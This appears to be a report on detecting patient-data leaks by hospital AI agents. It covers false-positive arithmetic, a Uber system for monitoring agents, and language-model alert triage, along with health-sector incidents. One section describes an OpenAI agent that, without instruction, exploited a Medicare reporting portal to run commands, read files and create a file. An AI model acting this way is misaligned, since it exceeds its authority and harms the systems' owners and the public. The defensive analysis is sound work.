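For half the alerts to be correct in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,500. Judging a detector by its error rates alone, without considering how rare leaks are, is called the base-rate fallacy. Test sets make this mistake easy because they usually contain a far higher proportion of positive cases than real traffic does. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites a test set in which 40% of the cases were positive. On that mix, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 98%.

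Each alert also takes time to check. *After the Breach* (2024), on how companies respond to security incidents, gives 15 minutes per alert as an example of a time limit for analysts. At that pace, checking the 1,095 alerts would take about 274 hours, and checking the 10,094 alerts would take about 2,500. If the agents sent the million messages in a month, the hospital would need nearly two full-time analysts in the first case and about 15 in the second.

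The figure of 100 leaks is invented, and the true number depends on what the hospital counts. If it counted every unneeded detail in messages between its own agents, as El Yagoubi and colleagues do, leaks would be common. With 10,000 leaks per million messages and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 91% of alerts would be correct, but staff would have to read almost 10,500 of them.

Leaks may also come in batches. A wrong address in one agent's instructions could cause all 100 leaks, and staff could then find the cause from a single alert. False alarms repeat as well, for example when a number on a standard form looks like a record number. Grouping similar alerts therefore saves time.

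### What a second check costs

A hospital can reduce false alarms by checking each alert again before anyone sees it. The hospital could require a corroborating field, such as a surname near the record number, or pass the message to a slower, more accurate classifier. The table starts from the detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate. It assumes 80% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones contain a corroborating field, and the slower classifier keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones.

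| Setup | Leaks found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 1,000 | 9% | 95% |
| With a corroborating field | 76 | 20 | 79% | 76% |
| With a second classifier | 86 | 50 | 63% | 86% |

Requiring a surname misses leaks that contain only a record number, which may include many of the short messages that agents write. It removes most false alarms caused by order numbers that look like record numbers, because a patient's surname rarely appears beside them, but it keeps those caused by permitted messages that contain both, such as a letter to Maria Okafor's insurer. If half of the 1,000 false alarms were permitted messages about real patients, and 80% of those contained the surname, 410 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 16%.

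A system built at Uber had a similar loss of recall. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which monitors AI agents on employees' laptops. One language model quickly screens each session. A second investigates flagged sessions and can look up source code, known attack methods and company policies. In a test with 42 malicious tasks and 260 harmless ones, the system found 66.7% of the malicious tasks and raised no false alarms.

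When the researchers removed the quick screening model and sent everything to the second model, recall rose to 80.5%, with two false alarms. The cost per task rose by 29%, and the average time rose from 18.5 to 28.1 seconds. They had instructed the screening model to pass on anything doubtful, but it still failed to pass on attacks that the second model would have caught. The test covered attacks in general, not patient data, and used models that are now old.

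A test with 260 harmless tasks is also too small to show that the false-positive rate is very low. Even with no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1%, or about 11,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a hospital would need to test about 3,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

### What operators report

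Surveys of the people who run data loss prevention (DLP) software suggest that about half of its alerts are false. In Cyberhaven's *The DLP Disconnect*, 300 security leaders put the average at 51%, and 65% said harmless alerts overwhelmed their teams. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals, mostly in the US and Canada. Mitchell's *Most DLP tools catch data loss only after exfiltration* (2026) reports that 54% of them said most of the alerts they reviewed were false.

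Those figures are much lower than the 91% in the worked example, but they may not measure the same thing. Someone who sees an alert on a permitted payroll file might call the alert correct because the file did contain sensitive data. Many of these organisations had also loosened their rules beforehand, which would have removed some false alarms.

In the survey, only 16% of respondents who had lost data said DLP blocked their most significant incident before the data left. Mitchell presents this as a share of all respondents, but Cloud Security Alliance limits it to those who had lost data. If that group is the 73% with a confirmed incident in the past two years, the 16% represents about 50 people.

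The question was about each organisation's worst incident, and a leak that the software stops is unlikely to become the worst one, so the 16% does not mean that DLP misses 84% of leaks. The figure also doesn't separate leaks that the software failed to recognise from leaks through routes it did not cover. Only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of sensitive data sent to generative AI tools, so many of the others may not know how much of that data their software misses.

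Enterprise Strategy Group's *Reinventing Data Loss Prevention* (2025) found that 72% of organisations consider their DLP software and policies challenging or very challenging to administer. The research firm surveyed 370 professionals at North American organisations with at least 1,000 employees, according to a summary by the vendor Harmonic Security. It also found that 92% think it important to reduce unnecessary alerts, but few people would disagree with that, and the figure does not measure how many such alerts they get. Thiemann, Marsh and Lundell write in a later brief, *Organizations Struggle to Manage Data Loss Prevention (DLP) Alert Noise* (2025), that security teams often lack the time to go through the alerts or the context to resolve them quickly.

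Too many alerts can lead to alert fatigue, in which staff check each one less carefully or stop checking. Nine in ten respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey reported at least one measurable effect of alert fatigue in the past year, and 21% linked staff resignations to the burden of DLP alerts. Organisations receive an average of 66 data security alerts a day, and their teams can review 63% of them, according to Microsoft's *Automate the triage of potential data and user risks to prioritize alerts*. If a hospital's staff reviewed a random 63% of alerts from a detector with 95% recall, they would see alerts for only about 60% of leaks.

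Most of these figures come from companies that sell related products. Jazz, which sponsored the Cloud Security Alliance survey, calls rule-based DLP "broken" and advertises a replacement. Cyberhaven also sells a replacement and advertises 90% fewer false positives. Some of its survey questions were leading, such as one asking whether relying on older DLP is like putting a finger in a dam, to which 66% agreed. Microsoft published its figure while announcing a tool for sorting alerts. The complaint is older than AI agents, since Cloud Security Alliance (2023) listed managing false positives among the problems its respondents faced. But the percentages are respondents' estimates, not counts from alert logs, and none is specific to hospitals.

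### Alerts that analysts have checked

No hospital appears to have published a log of its DLP alerts with the false ones counted. The closest equivalent for AI agents comes from Uber, where the system that Li and colleagues describe ran for more than ten months and processed over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Analysts labelled 34% of its alerts as true and 49% as false. The other 17% correctly detected harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers. Many of the false alarms came from long, complicated sessions, such as those in which an agent analysed a large codebase. Li and colleagues describe many of these alerts as cautious referrals that an analyst later cleared.

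The most common true alerts at Uber involved passwords and access keys that employees or agents had shared outside the company. Uber soon had too many of these alerts to review by hand, and they often appeared after the secrets had left the company. It therefore added a check that uses patterns and a measure of randomness to block prompts containing secrets before they reach the agent. Of the 212 different items the check flagged across hundreds of thousands of sessions, 206 were real secrets, a precision of 97.2%.

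A hospital should not expect patterns for patient data to be as precise as patterns for access keys. Access keys often have a distinctive format, and there is rarely a good reason to put one in a prompt. Record numbers are less distinctive, and there is more often a good reason to include one.

In security monitoring more generally, alerts about harmless activity can greatly outnumber alerts about attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were attacks, while 49% correctly matched activity with a legitimate business explanation.

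Hospitals have experience of monitoring on this scale, though of access to records rather than outgoing messages. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don’t Access That Medical Record If You Don’t Have To* (2018) describes a system called Protenus that analysed over 30 million accesses to patient records a day and sent suspicious ones to the privacy office. If it had wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, the office would have received 30,000 false cases a day. At 15 minutes per case, reviewing them would take more than 900 people. Software that checks every access, or every step an agent takes, needs a false-positive rate far below 0.1%.

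*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports a controlled trial in which email warnings sent after a detected unauthorised access to patient records were 95% effective in preventing employees from repeating it. The trial covered 444 employees at a large academic medical centre in 2018, according to MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, which lists Protenus as the trial's sponsor. The trial was registered as randomised but published as nonrandomised, which makes the evidence weaker.

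The 95% measures how well a warning changes employees' behaviour, not how well the software detects violations. It is a good reason to warn staff before blocking them. But a warning to an AI agent's owner helps only if the owner then changes the agent's instructions or permissions.

### Permitted messages that contain patient data

Finding protected health information (PHI) in a hospital's messages is weak evidence of a leak. According to Compliancy Group's *Cybersecurity Practice #4*, most health care staff need patient data to do their jobs and pass it between systems every day. Suppose that 300,000 of the million messages contain PHI, including the 100 leaks. A detector that finds PHI with 95% recall would raise about 285,000 alerts, even if it flagged almost none of the other messages. Only about one alert in 3,000 would be a leak.

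Cyberhaven's *DLP False Positives* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of false alarm. A content-match false positive is an alert on harmless data that looks sensitive, such as an invoice number with as many digits as a payment card. A workflow false positive is an alert on sensitive data sent by an authorised route that the policy does not recognise. Better patterns can reduce content-match false positives but not workflow false positives, such as an alert on Maria's letter to her insurer.

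Some health organisations avoid the problem by checking for unencrypted PHI, which is easier to define. UC Davis Health's *Reminder* (2022) describes software that emails the sender when it finds PHI in an unencrypted message. The University of Arizona uses DLP similarly for its health care units, and the software takes no further action if the sender has encrypted the email. This produces far fewer alerts than flagging all PHI, but it misses PHI sent to the wrong insurer in an encrypted email.

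A list of approved recipients is closer to what the law requires. The detector could ignore PHI sent to the patient's own insurer and flag PHI sent anywhere else. But if 30 of the 100 leaks were unneeded details sent to approved recipients, it would miss all 30, and its recall would fall from 95% to about 67%.

### How a wrong block can delay care

In the worked example, software with a false-positive rate of 0.1% that blocked every message it flagged would stop about ten harmless messages for each leak. A single wrong block can interrupt an agent's whole task. If the software checks all 40 messages in a task and its errors are independent, about 4% of tasks will have at least one wrong block. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 33% of tasks will. Real errors would probably cluster, so fewer tasks would have a wrong block, but some would have several.

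In Maria's case, the software might stop the scan request because it contains her genetic diagnosis. If the alert arrives on a Friday evening and nobody reviews it until Monday, the insurer won't get the request before then. The delay could be longer if the agent has recorded the request as sent, since nobody would know to send it again. A delay may do little harm if the scan is routine, but it could be dangerous if the blocked message were an urgent laboratory result or a medication list for an emergency department about to treat her.

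No published study appears to have measured how often blocking by DLP tools delays treatment. In Cyberhaven's survey, 41% of respondents said DLP blocked legitimate business activities, but that figure covers all industries and does not show how serious the delays were.

A hospital can reduce the danger by basing its response on the recipient and the urgency. It could allow messages to a verified hospital treating the patient and review them later, since they are exempt from HIPAA's minimum necessary standard. It could block PHI sent to an unknown web address, where a legitimate message is less likely. It could hold requests to insurers for a set time and alert a named person who can release them. The hospital's system would also need to notify the agent's software when it blocks a message.

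### How teams reduce alerts, and what they then miss

Security teams often loosen their rules when employees complain. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 71% of respondents said colleagues had objected to DLP enforcement in the past two years. Of those organisations, 66% reduced enforcement for particular teams or uses, 8% reduced it everywhere, and 3% cut back or paused the whole programme, as Mitchell reports.

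In **monitor-only mode**, the software records what it would have blocked but lets every message through. This avoids delays in care and is a sensible way to test a new rule, but it doesn't prevent leaks. Someone also has to read the log, because the deadline for reporting a leak can start when the software records it, even if no one has seen the record.

A team can make exceptions by telling DLP software to ignore a department, a recipient or a type of file. In Cyberhaven's survey, 32% of respondents had turned off DLP for the finance department, 42% had stopped inspecting large files, and 44% had stopped inspecting archives such as zip files. If a hospital stopped inspecting archives, an agent could compress a whole folder of charts and send it without inspection.

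Exceptions also tend to last. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. People added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of the exceptions were still in force after three years. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a particular method of attack. These were not DLP rules, and a hospital might review its own exceptions more often. But there too, adding an exception stops an annoying alert immediately, while removing one requires someone to find out why it is there.

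The safest exceptions use a condition that the sender cannot easily imitate. Of the exceptions based on a file's location or name, 64.1% would apply to any program that chose a suitable filename. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it exempted every attachment with "prior authorisation" in the title, because the agent chooses the title. An exception limited to one verified insurer address, one agent and one type of request would let through much less. The hospital could also give each exception an owner and an expiry date.

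To reduce false alarms, the software can require more matches, more supporting details or a higher confidence score before it raises an alert. With these higher thresholds, it detects large spreadsheets better than short messages in which an agent discusses one patient. This makes them poorly suited to patient data, because emailing one patient's diagnosis to a stranger can be a reportable breach.

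### Microsoft's steps for reducing false alarms

Besides exact data matching for known patients and nearby keywords for ordinary patterns, Microsoft's guide to reducing false alarms recommends several further steps:

- **Exclude impossible or irrelevant values.** Microsoft advises against using a birth-date detector that accepts recent or future dates, or an email-address detector that matches the organisation's own addresses. A hospital needs to be careful with recent dates, because excluding them would also exclude newborn babies.
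- **Test on samples first.** Microsoft recommends running a new detector on a limited set of documents and reviewing what it matches. For a hospital, the sample should include order forms, appointment letters and messages written by agents.
- **Report mistakes.** Staff can mark an item in SharePoint or OneDrive as a correct or incorrect match, and can send Microsoft a redacted copy to help improve its built-in detectors. A hospital would have to make sure that the redacted copy no longer identified the patient.
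- **Rebuild a poor classifier.** If a custom classifier raises many false alarms, Microsoft recommends deleting it and training a new one on a larger and more precise set of examples.
- **Combine a classifier with a pattern.** A hospital could require both medical subject matter and a record number. This would ignore public leaflets about heart disease, but also a summary that described Maria without her number.

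These steps mostly address content-match errors. Cyberhaven recommends first listing which people, applications and outside recipients take part in normal work, then writing rules based on that list. For agents, the list would have to cover each task, since one agent might write to insurers, pharmacies and patients on the same day.

Cyberhaven also recommends running a changed rule on past incidents before using it. This is an easy way to estimate how many old false alarms the new rule would remove. It gives a poor estimate of how many leaks the rule would miss, because the records contain only the leaks that someone noticed. A hospital could improve that estimate by adding test messages about invented patients.

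### Language models that sort alerts

Microsoft offers a language model agent that sorts DLP alerts into "needs attention" and "less urgent". It considers how sensitive the content is, whether the data left the organisation, what the policy was set to do, and whether someone removed or lowered a confidentiality label. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure DLP Alert Triage Agent* argues that as AI use grows, there are soon more alerts than people can review, and that an unread backlog is equivalent to no detection.

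Some evidence suggests that AI helps analysts. In a study with more than 140 participants, those with AI assistance finished investigations 45% to 61% faster, according to CIO Influence's *New Study from Cloud Security Alliance Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy*. Dropzone AI, which carried out the study with the Cloud Security Alliance, sells AI for investigating alerts. The participants investigated general security alerts, which may require less knowledge of what a particular recipient is allowed to see than alerts about patient data leaks do.

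Microsoft's tool also has limits that matter for patient data. According to Microsoft, it handles files of up to 2 MB and, if an alert involves more than ten, summarises only the ten that seem riskiest. It does not sort alerts from policies in simulation mode, Microsoft's version of monitor-only mode, so a hospital testing a new rule has to review those alerts by hand. It checks content only for the kinds of data named in the policy. If the policy names only record numbers, an alert will not get higher priority when the message also describes Maria's rare disease.

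Administrators can give the tool instructions in ordinary language, but it may misinterpret them. In one of Microsoft's examples, an administrator asks for alerts with tax or finance content and more than five card or social security numbers. The tool turns this into a logical formula without the necessary brackets, so under the usual rules of logic the formula would match any tax document, even one with no such numbers. The tool also changes "more than five" to "five or more". A newer version shows the administrator its interpretation for approval, which helps if the administrator checks it carefully.

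Instructions can also lower an alert's priority, with much the same effect as an exception. One of Microsoft's examples gives lower priority to alerts involving PDF or JPG files. In a hospital, those could include scanned referral letters and faxed test results. Analysts can also reclassify an alert and have the tool treat later ones the same way. If an analyst marks an agent's emails to an insurer as less urgent, the tool may give low priority to a later email that contains too much patient data.

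The sorting tool has to read the alerts, so it becomes another agent with access to patient data. Microsoft gives the tool permission to view flagged content and, for alerts from employees' computers, to download it. An outside company that sorts a hospital's alerts also gets access to patient data. Fortra's *Children's Hospital Protects Protected Health Information with Managed Data Loss Prevention* describes a network of 16 hospitals that had a small privacy team and sought an outside partner to review incidents.

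Sorting alerts lowers recall only if staff never read the ones at the bottom of the list. Suppose a tool marks 90% of the true alerts in the worked example as needing attention, along with 10% of the false ones. Staff would have about 186 alerts to read first instead of 1,095, and nearly half of the 186 would be leaks. The other 909 or so would include nine or ten leaks. If staff read those alerts later, they would only find the leaks later, but if nobody read them, recall would fall from 95% to about 86%. A hospital that cannot read them all could check a random 100 each month, which would contain about one leak on average.

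## Incidents in health services

Hospitals rarely publish their DLP alerts, but the law requires them to report some leaks, and these reports describe how the leaks happened and who noticed them. Four incidents involving AI tools and health services became public between late 2024 and October 2026. A note-taking tool in Ontario emailed details of seven patients to a mailing list. Microsoft's Copilot assistant summarised emails it should have skipped. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health statistics portal, and a worker at Johns Hopkins uploaded a spreadsheet of patients to an unapproved AI tool.

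No data loss prevention (DLP) alert appears to have revealed any of these incidents. Nobody seems to have tested detectors against them either, so any judgement about which detector could have caught them is an inference from how the methods work.

### A note-taking tool in Ontario

On 23 September 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital met online to discuss their liver patients. Otter.ai, a tool that records and transcribes meetings, joined the meeting and recorded it without notice. The fullest account is *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario.

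The Otter.ai account belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had received the meeting invitations at his personal email address, against hospital policy, and the organiser never took him off the list. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device. The tool found the meeting link in his personal calendar and joined without him.

In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, Scassa treats the tool as the doctor's AI agent. The tool may only have followed a fixed routine of joining every meeting in the calendar, which would make it a borderline case of an agent. But it used access that everyone had forgotten about, and a more capable agent could do the same.

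The conversation first went to Otter.ai, an outside company whose tool the hospital had not approved. The tool then emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the 65 people on the invitation, including the former doctor. The patient data included names, diagnoses and treatment.

The hospital found out because of that email. Scassa presumes that one or more of the recipients reported it. If the tool had sent its notes only to the account holder, the hospital might never have known.

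Getting the leaked data deleted was harder. Of the 65 people on the list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appear to have left the hospital. The hospital told the former doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office advised the hospital to ask Otter.ai directly, because the hospital was responsible for the data. The hospital reported the breach and wrote to five of the seven patients on 17 December, 85 days after the meeting; the other two had died. A US hospital would have had 60 days from discovering the breach to notify patients.

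As analysis, none of the four detectors had much chance of preventing this leak. The recording left as speech, and all four need text. The email then arrived from outside, so software that checks only outgoing messages would not have inspected it. If the hospital had also scanned incoming mail, the detectors would probably have performed as follows:

- **Pattern matching** would have had little to find, because the commissioner's list of exposed data doesn't include record numbers or birth dates.
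- **Exact data matching** would have failed for the same reason if record numbers were its primary field.
- **Document fingerprints** would have matched nothing, since the summary was new text.
- **A classifier** could have found the patients' names or recognised the medical subject, at least in the summary. The full transcript was behind a link, which a scanner may not follow.

Even a successful alert would have come after Otter.ai had the recording. It could only have helped the hospital to remove the email sooner.

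The hospital has since used its firewall to block Otter.ai and similar tools for people on site. That would probably not have stopped this recording, because the tool was running from a former employee's personal account. Two of the commissioner's recommendations address the cause more directly: a virtual lobby, where the host must approve each participant, and an audit of whether departing staff lose their access, including to calendar invitations.

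### The Copilot fault of early 2026

Organisations can attach a confidentiality label to an email and set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that keeps Copilot from using anything with that label. According to a Microsoft notice, when such a rule works, the user sees a message that company policy has restricted some content.

In January 2026 the rule stopped working for some emails. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, according to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, and Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February. Copilot was picking up labelled emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders, but other folders did not appear to be affected. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* reports that Copilot Chat summarised the emails in its "work tab" despite their labels.

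DLP software has to recognise sensitive data and then act on it. Here the emails were already labelled, so the failure was in enforcement. Suppose Maria Okafor's cardiologist emails a colleague about her genetic report and labels the message confidential. A copy stays in Sent Items. A week later the cardiologist asks Copilot to summarise recent correspondence, and the summary includes Maria's result.

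In our analysis, better detectors would not have helped, because the email was already labelled as sensitive. A longer list of patterns, a complete patient table or a more accurate classifier could only have given the system the same information.

The fault's seriousness depends on who saw the summaries. Microsoft told Windows Report (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*) that it involved emails the user had written, and that nobody gained access to "information they weren't already authorized to see". By that account, Maria's cardiologist would have read a summary of the cardiologist's own words, which is much less serious than an email to a stranger.

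The summary could still count as a leak, because the hospital had barred Copilot from the email and the contents reached it anyway. The cardiologist might also paste the summary into an unlabeled document. Microsoft's statement adds that its data protection policies "remained intact", which may be true of the rules administrators had written, but Copilot was not applying them.

*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) also dates the discovery to 21 January, but the fault could have been active earlier. Microsoft later deployed a fix to its business customers worldwide. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission* notes that the company had not disclosed how many customers were affected, so it is unknown how many hospitals were among them. No health organisation appears to have reported that patient data reached an unauthorised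 person this way, but this is only mildly reassuring because a hospital with the fault would not have received an alert about it.

A hospital can test for this kind of failure without waiting for its vendor. It could put a canary (a made-up value) in a labelled email in each folder, ask Copilot about the emails, and see whether the value appears. Testing only the inbox would have missed the failure in January. The hospital would also need to repeat the test after updates.

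### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server.

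No employee of the agency was involved, and nobody had told the agent to break in. OpenAI, rather than the agency, discovered the intrusion while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and its security team had documented the incident by 12 August.

OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell the agency. Its email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

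The usual figure for the delay is 84 days, based on the prime minister's dates of 18 June and 10 September, which White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*. In Australian time, the break-in happened early on 19 June, which makes the delay 83 days.

OpenAI told the agency by email that it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". When the prime minister announced the incident, he said that nobody believed "at this stage" that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) states more firmly that the agents did not access individuals' medical records, although it describes the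 portal as containing private information.

Later evidence is consistent with this. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, concludes that the incident matters less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness. On present evidence, the incident was a break-in at a health agency but did not leak patient data.

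OpenAI's finding is probably more reliable than a typical "no evidence" statement from a company that has lost data. A hacked organisation often has to guess what an intruder copied, whereas OpenAI controlled the intruder and could review its runs. But OpenAI had a stake in the result, so the agency's own server logs would be a useful check.

We infer that detectors of patient data could not have raised a correct alert, because no patient data is known to have moved. However, if Services Australia had fingerprinted its program files and scanned what the web server sent out, it might have recognised the parts that the agent copied. Ordinary security monitoring had a better chance of catching the incident, for example by alerting staff when a public reporting page starts running unfamiliar instructions or a new file appears on the server.

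The same would be true of a hospital with a weak patient portal. Its DLP policies may cover every agent it runs, but they do not cover outside agents. If an outside agent copied patient records, the hospital could detect this only by inspecting what its own server sends out.

PM&C found OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It expects more incidents and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since revealed comparable ones outside Australia. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the intrusion and its response. Australia now plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). A reporting duty would shorten the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the eight weeks before the discovery, when apparently nobody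 knew about the intrusion.

### Uploads at Johns Hopkins and elsewhere

At Johns Hopkins, an employee of the Bayview Medical Center uploaded a spreadsheet to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved. The spreadsheet covered 3,182 patients, according to Diaz. The incident did not involve an agent.

*Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026) reports that the uploaded spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September 2026. It may have included names, dates, record numbers, account numbers, departments, medications and staff names, but it had no Social Security numbers or financial account details. Johns Hopkins discovered the upload during an internal review, had the employee delete the conversation and the file, and asked the company behind the tool to delete the data too. It is unclear how much of the data the company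 had kept or looked at.

Johns Hopkins also offered credit monitoring, as Diaz reports. This is a common response to a data breach, but it is meant to detect financial fraud, whereas the spreadsheet mostly revealed who had been in hospital and which drugs they had received.

This is probably the incident that DLP had the best chance of stopping, provided the employee used a computer or network that the hospital's software inspected. Each row probably had a record number next to the patient's name, so exact data matching could have found thousands of strong matches. A classifier that labels names would also have found many names.

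Pattern matching might have done worse than expected. In a spreadsheet, a label such as "MRN" often appears only once, at the top of its column. If each row has about 100 characters, only the first two or three record numbers are within 300 characters of the label, so a rule that requires five labelled numbers would miss a file with more than 3,000 patients. A second rule that flags 20 or more unlabelled numbers would catch it. Fingerprints would have helped only if the hospital had already made them from the spreadsheet or the report it came from.

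*AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026) describes two similar cases that would have been harder for the same detectors to catch. Staff at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York entered patient data into AI and machine learning tools between 10 and 20 June 2026. The institution found out on 6 September, at least 78 days later. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) describes the data as part of radiology research.

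The Weill Cornell data had no patient names, but it did have record numbers, examination numbers, and the dates and times of scans. Exact data matching could have found the record numbers, but a rule that also required the patient's surname would have missed all of them. That requirement is most likely to fail with research data, because researchers often remove names from it.

The other case involved two mental health facilities run by Washington State. At one, an employee repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries, and uploaded the names, diagnoses and medications of 12 patients. A similar incident at the other facility affected four patients. An employee who uploads one patient's details at a time would stay below most count thresholds. The description of the data doesn't mention record numbers, so exact data matching might have had nothing to look up. A classifier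 could have found the names, and a much simpler rule could have warned about, or blocked, any upload to ChatGPT from a work computer.

| Upload | Patients | Names included | Record numbers included | Detector with the best chance (analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Bayview | 3,182 | Yes | Yes | Exact data matching |
| Weill Cornell | Not stated | No | Yes | Exact data matching that does not require a name |
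| Washington State facilities | 16 | Yes | Not mentioned | Classifier that labels names |

### How common agents and unapproved tools are

Surveys give some idea of how many health organisations could have incidents like these. Bettelheim cites a survey of 250 leaders, done for Imprivata, that found agents in production at 28% of organisations. If the leaders were a random sample, the true share would be between about 22% and 34%, but they may not have been. Imprivata also sells security products, so it benefits when hospitals see agents as a growing risk.

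In a survey by The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, 40% of hospital staff said they had discovered colleagues using an AI tool without authorisation, and 20% admitted to having done so themselves, according to 葉. The first number could exaggerate the problem, because many people may have noticed the same colleague. The second is probably too low, since some people won't admit to breaking a rule.

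Neither figure measures leaks, because someone who uses an unapproved tool to reword a staff rota has not disclosed any patient data. But if a hospital has 5,000 employees, 20% of them have used such a tool, and one in ten of those users has pasted in something about a patient, then 100 employees may each have caused a reportable breach.

Leaders may know less about unapproved AI agents than their staff do. Pogorelec's article for Help Net Security reported a November 2026 survey of 151 healthcare leaders. The article's main point was that organisations cannot govern tools they haven't found. A leader who reports no unapproved agents may have none, or may have no way of finding them. Even a random sample of 151 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

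The surveys also do not distinguish an organisation with one agent that books appointments from one with 50 agents that read charts, since both count as having agents in production. Estimating how often agents leak data requires the number of tasks they perform, which these surveys do not provide.

### Why known incidents say little about how often leaks occur

A leak becomes a known incident only if someone notices it and makes it public. The share of leaks that people notice and the share of those that become public are both unknown, and they differ greatly between kinds of leak.

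Suppose a group of hospitals has 20 large uploads of patient data to unapproved tools in a year, and half of them become public. Its agents also send 2,000 messages containing a patient detail that the recipient should not have, and one in 1,000 of these becomes public. The public record would show 10 uploads and two messages, so uploads would seem five times as common as messages, although there were 100 times as many messages.

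Something made each of these incidents easier to discover. The Ontario tool emailed its notes to dozens of people. The Copilot fault affected a product with many customers, any of whom could notice it. OpenAI had records of what its agent did. If an agent added a genetic test report to a letter to an insurer, the leak would be much harder to notice, because the insurer's clerk might simply file the report.

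Reporting rules also make large incidents more visible, since US hospitals have to notify the media only of large breaches. News reports did cover an incident involving four patients in Washington State, but alongside larger cases.

Incident records can also omit an AI agent's role in a leak. If an agent emails a letter to the wrong clinic, the hospital may report only a misdirected email. Counting entries in AI incident databases can miss incidents too. The AI Incident Database files the letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario under a broader entry about transcription services and workplace conversations, so a count of entries would not show a separate hospital incident.

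Some biases can make AI incidents seem more common than they are. Journalists are currently very interested in AI, so a spreadsheet uploaded to a chatbot may get more coverage than the same spreadsheet emailed to the wrong address. Several outlets covered the Johns Hopkins upload, so someone counting articles could mistake it for several incidents.

None of these cases involved a hospital's own approved agent sending patient data to an outsider. Such leaks may be rare, agents may be too new in hospitals for many leaks to have happened, or the leaks may have gone unnoticed. If each leak independently had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 300 leaks had become public. With a 10% chance, the same would be true of only about 28 leaks. The absence of known cases is therefore reassuring only to the extent that hospitals can notice such leaks.

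A hospital could estimate its own leak rate by having staff read a random sample of its agents' messages, including those that no detector flagged. This works well for common problems, such as unneeded details in letters to insurers, but badly for rare ones. If one in every 10,000 messages were a leak, more than a third of random samples of 10,000 messages would contain no leaks.
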